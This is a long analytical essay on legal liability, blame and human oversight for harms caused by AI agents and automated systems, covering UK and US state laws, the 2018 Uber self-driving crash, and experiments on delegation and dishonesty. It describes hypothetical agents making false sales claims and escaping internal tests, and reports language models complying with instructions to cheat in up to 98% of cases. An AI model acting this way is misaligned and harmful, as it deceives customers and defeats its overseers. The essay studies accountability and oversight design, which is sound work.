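The Home Office also advises companies to record any decision not to guard against a particular risk, with the name and position of the person who authorised it. Had the fish distributor followed this advice, somebody would have had to sign a decision to leave the agent's total spending uncapped, and that person would have been a better candidate for blame than the purchasing manager.

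A court therefore has to consider whether the procedures were good enough, not just whether they existed. But it does so after at least one fraud has got past them, and largely from the company's own records. The law firm WilmerHale, in *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), says these cases often depend on what a company can prove afterwards. It advises companies to keep the prompts, drafts and approval records behind any public statement that AI helped to write. It also recommends testing AI controls against realistic failures and reviewing the risks whenever a model changes materially. These tests and reviews would do more for safety than the records alone.

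### Fraud without a dishonest human

An AI agent is almost certainly not an associated person, because the Act requires a "person" and UK law does not treat software as one. The Home Office describes an "agent" as typically someone with authority to make contracts for the organisation. Some AI agents do this, but the word still refers to people and companies.

The agent's developer could be an associated person if it performs services on the deployer's behalf, as a supplier might when it answers a retailer's customers in the retailer's name. A developer that only provides software to the retailer probably would not qualify, because the Home Office excludes people who supply goods or who provide services to an organisation, as its outside lawyers do. In either case, someone would still have to commit the fraud.

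Fraud by false representation, the kind most relevant here, requires a person to act dishonestly, to know that a statement is or might be untrue or misleading, and to intend a gain or a loss. Courts judge dishonesty by the standards of ordinary decent people, given what the accused knew or believed.

Suppose a large English dealer tells an AI agent to sell as many second-hand canal boats as it can. The agent starts telling buyers that a surveyor has recently checked the hull, although nobody has looked at some hulls for ten years. Sixty people rely on this claim when they buy boats, and several of the boats leak.

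If nobody at the dealer knew, nobody committed fraud, so the dealer cannot be guilty of failing to prevent it, even if it had no prevention procedures. The buyers could still sue for misrepresentation, which does not require dishonesty in civil law.

Suppose a sales manager reads the transcripts in June, sees what the agent is doing and keeps quiet because she earns commission. Prosecutors could argue that she was making the false statements through the agent. They could also show that she intended the dealer to benefit, since the Home Office infers such intent when a salesperson's commission depends on the company's sales. The dealer would need its defence only if prosecutors established both points.

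The offence gives the dealer much less reason to supervise its agent than to supervise its managers. A dealer that reads the transcripts and corrects the agent is safe, but a dealer whose staff innocently never read them is also safe and avoids the work of reading them.

WilmerHale thinks prosecutors can often find a dishonest human. In its example, a finance director approves an AI-drafted announcement that a project has become a profitable contract, knowing that nobody has signed the contract yet. Investigators would examine what the director knew, what instructions the AI system received and whether the director had a chance to check the draft, and would care little that the error began in the software. WilmerHale adds that an employee who knows AI's limits but approves a statement without checking it may also be dishonest.

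That argument is persuasive for the finance director, who knew the facts, but weaker for an employee who knows only that AI systems sometimes make mistakes. WilmerHale itself describes the added risk as marginal.

Training employees about AI errors helps a company to show that its procedures were reasonable, but it also helps prosecutors to show that an employee knew a statement might be false. A company that gives a junior employee an hour's training and 200 statements a day to approve therefore improves its own legal position and worsens hers.

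Parliament could close the gap by making companies liable for failing to prevent conduct by an AI agent that would be fraud if a person did it knowingly. The Illinois bill SB 3444 defines some harms in roughly this way, although its purpose is to limit liability.

### Less punishment in the United States

American federal law is harsher on liability. A company is generally guilty of crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, however good its compliance programme was. The programme is considered at sentencing, under the guidelines for organisations that the US Sentencing Commission introduced in 1991.

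A court first sets a base fine and then calculates a culpability score, which starts at five points. An effective compliance programme subtracts three points. If nothing else changes the score, a base fine of $10 million leads to a fine of $10–20 million without the credit and $4–8 million with it. This 60% reduction is larger than the discount at which the firm in the earlier example dropped its hidden care. But the credit reduces only the fine, not the compensation that a court orders the company to pay its victims.

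A programme can count as effective even if it failed to prevent the crime. But the company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime after learning of it, and usually also if its top managers took part.

In a 2022 report on the guidelines' first thirty years, the Sentencing Commission found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since fiscal year 1992 had earned this credit. About nine in ten of the 4,946 had no compliance programme.

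Companies with convincing programmes often settle with prosecutors and are never sentenced, so the count does not prove that judges are strict. The Department of Justice tells its prosecutors to consider whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Since 2024 its guidance has also covered how companies manage the risks of AI. These are good criteria, but prosecutors mostly apply them in private negotiations, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often a programme that merely looked good satisfied them.

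### Texas rewards companies that find their own violations

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or in a way that deliberately encourages people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and a company that corrects a violation within 60 days of a warning avoids a lawsuit. The penalty for a violation that can't be corrected is between $80,000 and $200,000.

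The Act presumes that all defendants used reasonable care, even those that had no controls. It is unclear what this presumption achieves, since the main prohibitions depend on what a company intended, not on how careful it was.

The Act's complete defence is more useful. A company is not liable if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing or following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with a voluntary guide to generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognised framework. A company that follows a framework but does not discover the violation therefore cannot use this defence.

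Suppose a manager at a Texas trucking company tells its recruitment agent to reject women, and an internal review uncovers the instruction. If the company follows the NIST guide, it is not liable to the state. Read literally, the defence applies even if the company leaves the instruction in place. A judge might well reject that reading, because one of the Act's stated purposes is to protect people from known risks. The rejected women could still sue under federal employment law.

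If the agent had begun rejecting women without such an instruction, as the garden centre's agent did, the company would probably not have broken the Texas Act, because a discriminatory effect is not enough to prove intent. As in the British boat example, a court considers the company's controls only after it has found that a human had the wrong state of mind. The attorney general also cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, which would probably protect a developer whose agents escaped from an internal test.

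### Colorado gives up its presumption

Colorado's first AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, whether or not anyone intended it. A deployer that performed the law's duties would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Those duties included a risk management programme, a yearly impact assessment and a yearly review to ensure that the system was not discriminating. Because of the review, the presumption would have depended on more than paperwork. A deployer that had overlooked obvious discrimination might have struggled to show that it had done the review properly.

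The law also gave a complete defence to a company that discovered a violation, corrected it and otherwise followed a recognised framework. The company had to prove it met these conditions. Unlike the Texas defence, this one expressly required the company to correct the violation. Neither protection would have helped an employer if a rejected applicant sued under another law.

Colorado repealed the law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The legislature acted after critics said the law's duties would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

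The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), imposes no duty of reasonable care and therefore contains no presumption that a company met one. It states twice that complying with it is no defence to breaking any other law.

If the garden centre chain were hiring in Colorado, it would have to tell each rejected applicant within 30 days what part the agent played in the decision. An applicant could then request a review by a trained person with authority to overturn the decision, who must examine the original evidence and not simply defer to the system. The chain would have to provide this review only to the extent that was commercially reasonable, which might be limited with 8,400 rejections. In a discrimination suit, fault would be divided between the chain and the developer according to their conduct, and neither could use a contract to pass the cost of its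 own fault to the other.

This is closer to outcome accountability than the 2024 law was. But the chain would no longer have to check for discrimination, and the state would give it no credit for checking. Nearly all of the incentive has to come from the threat of lawsuits, so much depends on whether the notices give applicants enough information to sue.

### Immunity for publishing a safety plan

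The Illinois General Assembly's bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers of very large AI models against claims by victims as well as by the state. A developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that the model caused or materially enabled. The harm must involve either chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or conduct that happens without meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a human did it. The second category can include harm caused by an AI agent acting on its own.

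The developer would write its own protocol. The bill lists topics the protocol must cover, including tests, risk thresholds and how the developer assesses whether its safeguards work, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Immunity depends on the developer having followed the protocol before releasing the model, but not on following it afterwards, when most of the harm would happen.

Suppose an agent shuts down a city's water treatment plant and 150 people become seriously ill. The developer had skipped a test that its competitors routinely run, but its protocol did not include that test. Unless the victims could prove recklessness, they would get nothing from the developer. The bill would therefore encourage developers to commit to less in their protocols, since they would then have less to comply with. If the agent had made only 90 people ill, the harm would not count as critical,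 and the victims could sue for ordinary negligence.

A supporter of the defence could answer that no developer can insure against a catastrophe of this size, and that unlimited claims might keep useful models off the market. These are reasons to cap damages or create a public compensation fund, but not to leave victims with nothing.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that good legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project said in WIRED that 90% of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill*, 2026). The question, as he described it, left out the bill's conditions, so opposition to this particular bill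 is probably lower.

The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes as a set of safety rules for the most advanced models. SB 315 requires developers to publish a safety framework, which SB 3444 had made a condition of immunity. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that the law requires outside audits from 2028 and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

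### Whether courts can recognise a programme that works

A defence based on good procedures is reliable only to the extent that courts can tell good procedures from ones that merely look good. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec doubted that courts could do this in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). By then, US law reduced or removed liability for companies with "effective" compliance structures in fields from environmental protection to employment discrimination. Krawiec found little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they may largely be for show.

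Krawiec's explanation is that any company can copy the features visible to a court, such as a code of conduct or a training course, whether or not it wants its employees to obey. The law then deters too little misconduct, and companies spend heavily on programmes that may not work. She argues that the approach survives because legislators leave terms such as "effective" vague, and those who fill in the meaning include companies, which want less liability, and the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services.

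SB 3444 is especially open to this criticism because developers would have written the standard that protected them. The British defence is less open to it because a court can reject a well-documented programme that ignored an obvious risk. But a company could still have paperwork for all six of the Home Office's principles without stopping any fraud.

Courts may have better evidence about AI agents than Krawiec had about human employees. A developer can run an agent on the same thousand tasks with and without a control and count the harmful actions, whereas a bank cannot repeat the same year with and without an ethics course. A court could refuse the defence to a company that had never tested its controls this way.

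However, such a test covers only part of a control. It can show that a monitor raises an alert when an agent misbehaves, but not whether the staff on call will stop the agent. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the hacking test continued.

Refusing all credit may also discourage the boat dealer, like the company in Arlen and Kraakman's example, from looking for problems that others could use against it.

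I think this reply justifies a narrower reward than most of these rules offer. It supports credit for finding, correcting and reporting a problem, which a company can't easily do just for show, but not for a programme that found nothing. The US sentencing guidelines already lean this way. They take five points off a company's score if it promptly reports its own crime, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility, compared with three for its compliance programme.

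The reply also doesn't justify rewarding companies at their victims' expense. If the boat dealer reads its transcripts, corrects the agent and tells the buyers, the state could reasonably waive a penalty, but the dealer should still compensate the buyers for their leaking boats. A separate penalty of the kind Arlen and Kraakman proposed, for dealers that never read their transcripts, could still make reading them worthwhile.

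## The 2018 Uber crash: when the human supervisor takes the blame

The defences in the last section reward companies for their controls. One common control is a human supervisor, whom people can blame when something goes wrong, unlike a log or a permission limit. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged only one person, Rafaela Vasquez, who sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

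### What the car detected

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates accidents to prevent new ones and does not assign legal fault. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Just before ten at night, the car was traveling at about 44 mph and Herzberg was crossing well away from any crosswalk.

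| Seconds before impact | What happened in the car |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object that was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object several times |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
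| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's training course had drivers practise for this with motorised dummies.

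Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. The driver was supposed to handle such emergencies, but she got no signal when the delay began.

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not handle competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber fixed the conflict by changing the frequency of its radars, and left Volvo's system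 on.

### What Vasquez was doing, and who was watching her

A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

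Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial settled what she was looking at.

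Uber originally put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on the software's behaviour. In autumn 2017 it gave the driver a tablet that made the notes easier and removed the second employee, which let it put more cars on the road. A second employee might have noticed the danger or told the driver to put her phone away.

Uber had banned phones and installed the camera, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban, retrained nine and dismissed nine, so Uber knew that drivers used their phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked a recording of Vasquez. She had completed the route 73 times and received an award for her performance. The self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience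 in safety management.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, along with its failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Research cited in the report finds that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore make the human a worse safeguard, and a company that removes other safeguards because the software is doing well weakens its protection further.

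### One settlement and one defendant

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days of the crash. Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, reported that the family's lawyer did not reveal the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the settlement was large enough to make better supervision worth its cost to Uber.

The local prosecutor's office, in Maricopa County, passed the case to another county because it had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber (Jones Day, 2019). That county's attorney replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She did recommend that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and when.

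Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County. Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee.

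Vasquez's presence in the car had already helped Uber before the crash. An order that Arizona's governor signed on 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to file a statement that the cars met certain conditions, including that they could bring themselves to a reasonably safe state if the software failed. Companies with a person in the car did not have to file anything. The state treated the driver as a control without asking whether she could do the job or whether anyone checked that she did. After the crash, her presence gave prosecutors a defendant who had plainly neglected a simple duty. Building a case around a braking delay, a radar conflict and a staffing decision would have been much harder, since these probably involved many people.

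### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish developed the idea of a moral crumple zone from accidents like this one. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, writes that a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. This can happen without anyone intending it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident.

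Elish does not think that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer got the blame instead of the technicians. She uses the contrast to suggest when the operator is most at risk:

- The accident gets heavy publicity at once, before anyone has investigated it. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.
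- The operator seems to be in a position to act, but lacks the information, the authority or the practical ability to do it well. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' reports of pain.
- The technology works as its makers designed it, so the only visible failure is the human one. The Therac-25 had a software error that investigators could point to.

The Tempe crash fits the first and last of these well. Within days, the city's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The car had also delayed its braking as Uber intended.

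The middle condition fits less well. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and could take the wheel at any time. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB estimated that someone watching the road would have had at least two seconds to respond, so she did not have to react instantly.

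### Why an inattentive overseer can deserve blame

Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones, and Arizona law forbids drivers from watching video. Her training had covered pedestrians who cross in the wrong place. If she was watching a television show, as the NTSB's evidence suggests, that was her choice and had nothing to do with how the braking software worked. Automation complacency explains why her attention might drift, but it is a weaker excuse for setting up a phone before the drive began.

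This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Vasquez was only a scapegoat, but it does not clear Uber, because both can be at fault for the same death. Uber employed 254 drivers in Tempe to watch for hours at a time as cars mostly drove themselves. It was reasonable to expect each driver to stay off the phone, but also predictable that some would not. A company has to plan for such lapses across its workforce, even if each one is the driver's own fault.

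Elish's term fits the way the blame was divided better than it fits Vasquez being blamed at all. She was held responsible for using her phone, but no court examined Uber's decisions to remove the second employee, leave the recordings unwatched and switch off Volvo's automatic braking.

### How people divide blame between a driver and a car

Prosecutors and jurors may be inclined to divide blame this way. Awad, Levine et al. (2020) asked Americans about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

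When the main driver was driving correctly and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the backup, whether it was human or machine. But when the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it, as in Tempe, they blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
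| 1: basic version | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2: compared with cars that have one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3: the car must hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4: story told as a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5: newspaper article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Another comparison in the second study matters more for companies that use human supervisors. When a fully automated car failed to avoid the pedestrian, the machine's average blame rating was 75.6. When a human backup also failed, the machine's rating was about 16 points lower, at 59.5, although it had made the same mistake.

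Awad and Levine conclude that juries may put too little pressure on carmakers, and that national safety rules may be needed to add more. The evidence for this is mixed. In the representative sample, the human received only 2.6 points more blame, too little to explain why Vasquez was charged and Uber was not. Awad and Levine do not report the 16-point comparison for that sample. The stories also did not include a driver streaming a television show or a company that had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking, and these details could change the ratings a lot in either direction.

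### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem begins when lawmakers require a human overseer at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms, for example to help judges decide whom to release before trial. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They defer to bad advice from algorithms, override good advice, and often can't tell the two apart.

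The policies also make matters worse by giving flawed systems legitimacy. An agency can answer doubts about its algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and when a decision turns out badly, it can blame that human. Both the agency and the company that sold the algorithm benefit. Arizona's order had a similar effect when it let Uber skip a safety statement because a person was in the car.

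Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its overseers can do their job. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a competent overseer with training, authority and support, but it does not require proof that the oversight works.

Weak oversight is better than none if everything else stays the same, because a driver who watches the road two-thirds of the time will prevent some crashes. But Uber relied on the driver when it designed the braking delay and switched off Volvo's system, so her presence allowed the company to run a more dangerous car. Green's evidence comes from government offices, where overseers read files and have more than a few seconds, so it may not apply to cars in every detail.

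### Benavides v. Tesla: a jury blames both

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for another crash between a driver and a company. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car ran a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued he alone was to blame.

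The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

McGee was as obviously careless as Vasquez, but that did not end the inquiry into Tesla. The plaintiffs argued that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The NTSB had made similar criticisms after an earlier fatal crash. According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, drivers can stop paying attention for long periods, and checking whether they touch the steering wheel does not adequately prevent this. The agency had recommended that carmakers stop such systems from working in conditions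 they were not designed for.

Tesla's 33% share of the compensation would, on its own, have given it only a weak incentive to take care. Paying 33% of the harm amounts to a 67% discount, and in the earlier numerical example the firm dropped its hidden care at a 50% discount. Few drivers could pay the other $86 million, so victims would bear much of the loss. Punitive damages raised the amount Tesla owed to almost twice the total compensation. But juries award them only for especially bad conduct, and a carmaker can't easily predict when they will.

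### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance who is accountable for a self-driving car's driving. The government plans to bring its main rules into force in the second half of 2027. A car can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching it in order to intervene immediately. The company responsible for the car, the "authorised self-driving entity", must ensure that the car continues to meet that standard. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and hiding safety information from them can be a crime.

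The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. If the car signals her to take over, it must give her enough time, and she becomes responsible when that time runs out. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A separate law from 2018 requires the car's insurer to compensate victims first and then lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to wait for the companies to settle who that was.

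The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because the test car needed constant watching and so could not have been authorised. But it would prevent a company from selling a car as self-driving while relying on the customer to brake in an emergency. Its weakness is that a carmaker can avoid the new duties by continuing to call its product driver assistance, even when the system works well enough to make drivers inattentive. The driver then remains responsible for everything the car does, as with Autopilot.

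### What the overseer of an AI agent needs

People who supervise AI agents have more time than Vasquez did, but usually less to look at. Suppose an energy supplier's agent proposes 600 disconnections a day for unpaid bills, and one employee has to approve each of them. Checking a case properly takes three minutes, so she can check 160 in an eight-hour day and has to approve the other 440 with little or no checking. If one of those 440 disconnections cuts off a man who depends on a dialysis machine, the fault lies with whoever gave her 600 cases. If his case was one of the 160 she had time to check, and she approved it while watching a television show, she deserves blame.

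She needs information as well as time. Even three hours would not help her if her screen showed how much the man owes but not that he has medical equipment at home. The software should also draw her attention to the cases it handles badly. Nineteen minutes before the Tempe crash, the car warned Vasquez that its software was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later. On the NTSB's figures, she would have had just enough time to stop if the car had alerted her when its radar first detected Herzberg and she had responded as quickly. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the alerts if the car sounded one for every object it could not identify, so the designer has to decide what warrants an alert and should be accountable for that decision.

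The employee also needs the authority to refuse a disconnection, and to stop the agent if she sees the same mistake ten times in a morning. Formal authority does little good if her manager marks her down for every delay.

An overseer with all of this can still grow complacent when the agent is right for weeks. The supplier can measure this complacency by adding a few disconnections it knows are wrong to her queue, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many she catches. If she catches nine out of ten and then misses a real error while she was on her phone, it is fair to ask her why. But if she and her colleagues all catch only three out of ten, the supplier knows its control does not work and can no longer fairly blame the person on duty for the next mistake.

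## Experiments on delegation, blame and judging people by process or result

In the studies of shared driving, people rated blame for imaginary crashes, so nobody lost anything by being blamed. In other experiments, participants could take real money from the people they held responsible, which gave decision-makers a reason to avoid blame. Many did so by letting somebody else decide.

### Punishment follows the decision

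In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, with each point worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split, with five points for everyone, or an unfair one, with nine points each for A and B and one each for the other two players, the receivers. A could also make B choose. Afterwards, a randomly selected receiver could spend one point to take up to seven points from the other players.

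In another version, A could let a die roll decide, with a 40% chance of the unfair split. In a third, A could not choose the unfair split directly.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points A lost | Average points B lost |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A let B decide, and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A let the die decide | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or let B decide, and B chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

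A could have guaranteed a fair split in every row, yet A lost less than a third as much when B made the unfair choice as when A made it. The players in A's position seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers could not. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers never became harsher towards people who delegated.

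Delegating to B mostly shifted the punishment from A to B. Together they lost 5.27 points when A delegated, about as much as the 5.02 they lost when A chose. Delegating to the die reduced the total punishment. In that version, the two players lost 4.99 points when A chose the unfair split and 3.66 when the die produced it.

An AI agent selects among options, as B does, but as with the die, nobody can take money from it. If people treat the agent like B, they will direct most of their anger at something that can't pay. If they treat it like the die, the person who used it will escape only about a third of the blame.

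Bartling and Fischbacher also suggest measuring each player's responsibility by how much their move raised the chance of the bad result. In the main version, the unfair split happened in 39% of groups overall and in 40% of those where A delegated. Delegating raised the chance by one percentage point, and B's choice of the unfair split raised it from 40% to 100%, so by this measure A bears about 2% of the responsibility. The measure, which they calculated from what people expected the players to do, explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based only on how unequal the result was and 29% for one based on the players' intentions.

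The measure ignores chance, because a die can't be responsible for anything, so its results for AI agents depend heavily on whether an agent counts as a player or a die. Suppose everyone expects a company to keep a clerk who makes a serious error in 1% of cases, but it replaces the clerk with an agent that makes one in 5%. The agent then makes a serious error. If the agent counts as a player, the company raised the chance of an error by 4 percentage points and the agent raised it by 95, so the company bears about 4% of the responsibility. If the agent counts as a die, the company bears all of it. The measure was designed to predict punishment, and it would be a poor rule for a court to adopt without first deciding whether an agent is a player or a die.

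Delegating can reduce punishment even when the intermediary has no real choice. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which one player could take $10 from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share with a third person. Observers punished players who did this less than players who kept the $10 without using an intermediary, although the third person got nothing either way.

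These experiments are better evidence about informal blame than about lawsuits. The players were students who didn't know each other and had a few dollars at stake. A had no duty to supervise B and no way to do so. An employer is usually legally liable for what its employees do at work, regardless of how the victims feel. Informal blame still matters in companies, because it affects whom managers dismiss and whom prosecutors charge.

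### Giving a machine only a goal

Delegation can also change how people behave when nobody will punish them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants roll a die in private, report the result, and earn one US cent per point reported. Someone who always reports a six earns 60 cents over ten rolls.

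The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report their own rolls or to have a machine report them. People who used the machine gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
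| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let 801 participants choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty in each condition was almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit expresses only a preference and leaves the false reports to the machine, without having to spell out a lie such as reporting every two as a six. The exact percentages depend partly on how the researchers classify the answers, since a dial with seven settings offers more ways to cheat a little than a choice of three datasets. But the main results also held when they compared the numbers that people or their machines reported.

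The English boat dealer also set a vague goal when it told its agent to sell as many boats as it could, without asking it to lie about the hulls. The experiment suggests that a vague goal can make it easier for people to be dishonest while feeling innocent. A company should therefore record who set an agent's goal as carefully as it records who approved the agent's actions.

Most people now give agents instructions in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and an AI model. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from the model than from the human. The models complied far more often than people did. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Many of the 975 people who played the human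 agent refused and reported honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying.

The team then repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare no income, a lower rate than in the first game. Across the two games, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest requests. A company that replaces a salesperson with an agent may therefore lose a safeguard it never listed, the chance that the salesperson would refuse a dishonest request.

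Extra instructions to the models reduced cheating, but a general reminder about fairness did less than a direct ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best when the researchers added it to the user's message. A deployer that relied on such bans would have to think of every kind of dishonesty in advance. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current models. The findings about people should hold for longer, because they don't depend on which model receives the goal.

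It is less clear how the findings apply to employees. The participants worked alone and kept the money. An employee has colleagues who may notice, and the employer usually keeps most of the profit, but the employee's bonus may be far larger than 60 cents. The order of the four conditions is probably more likely to hold in a company than the percentages are.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

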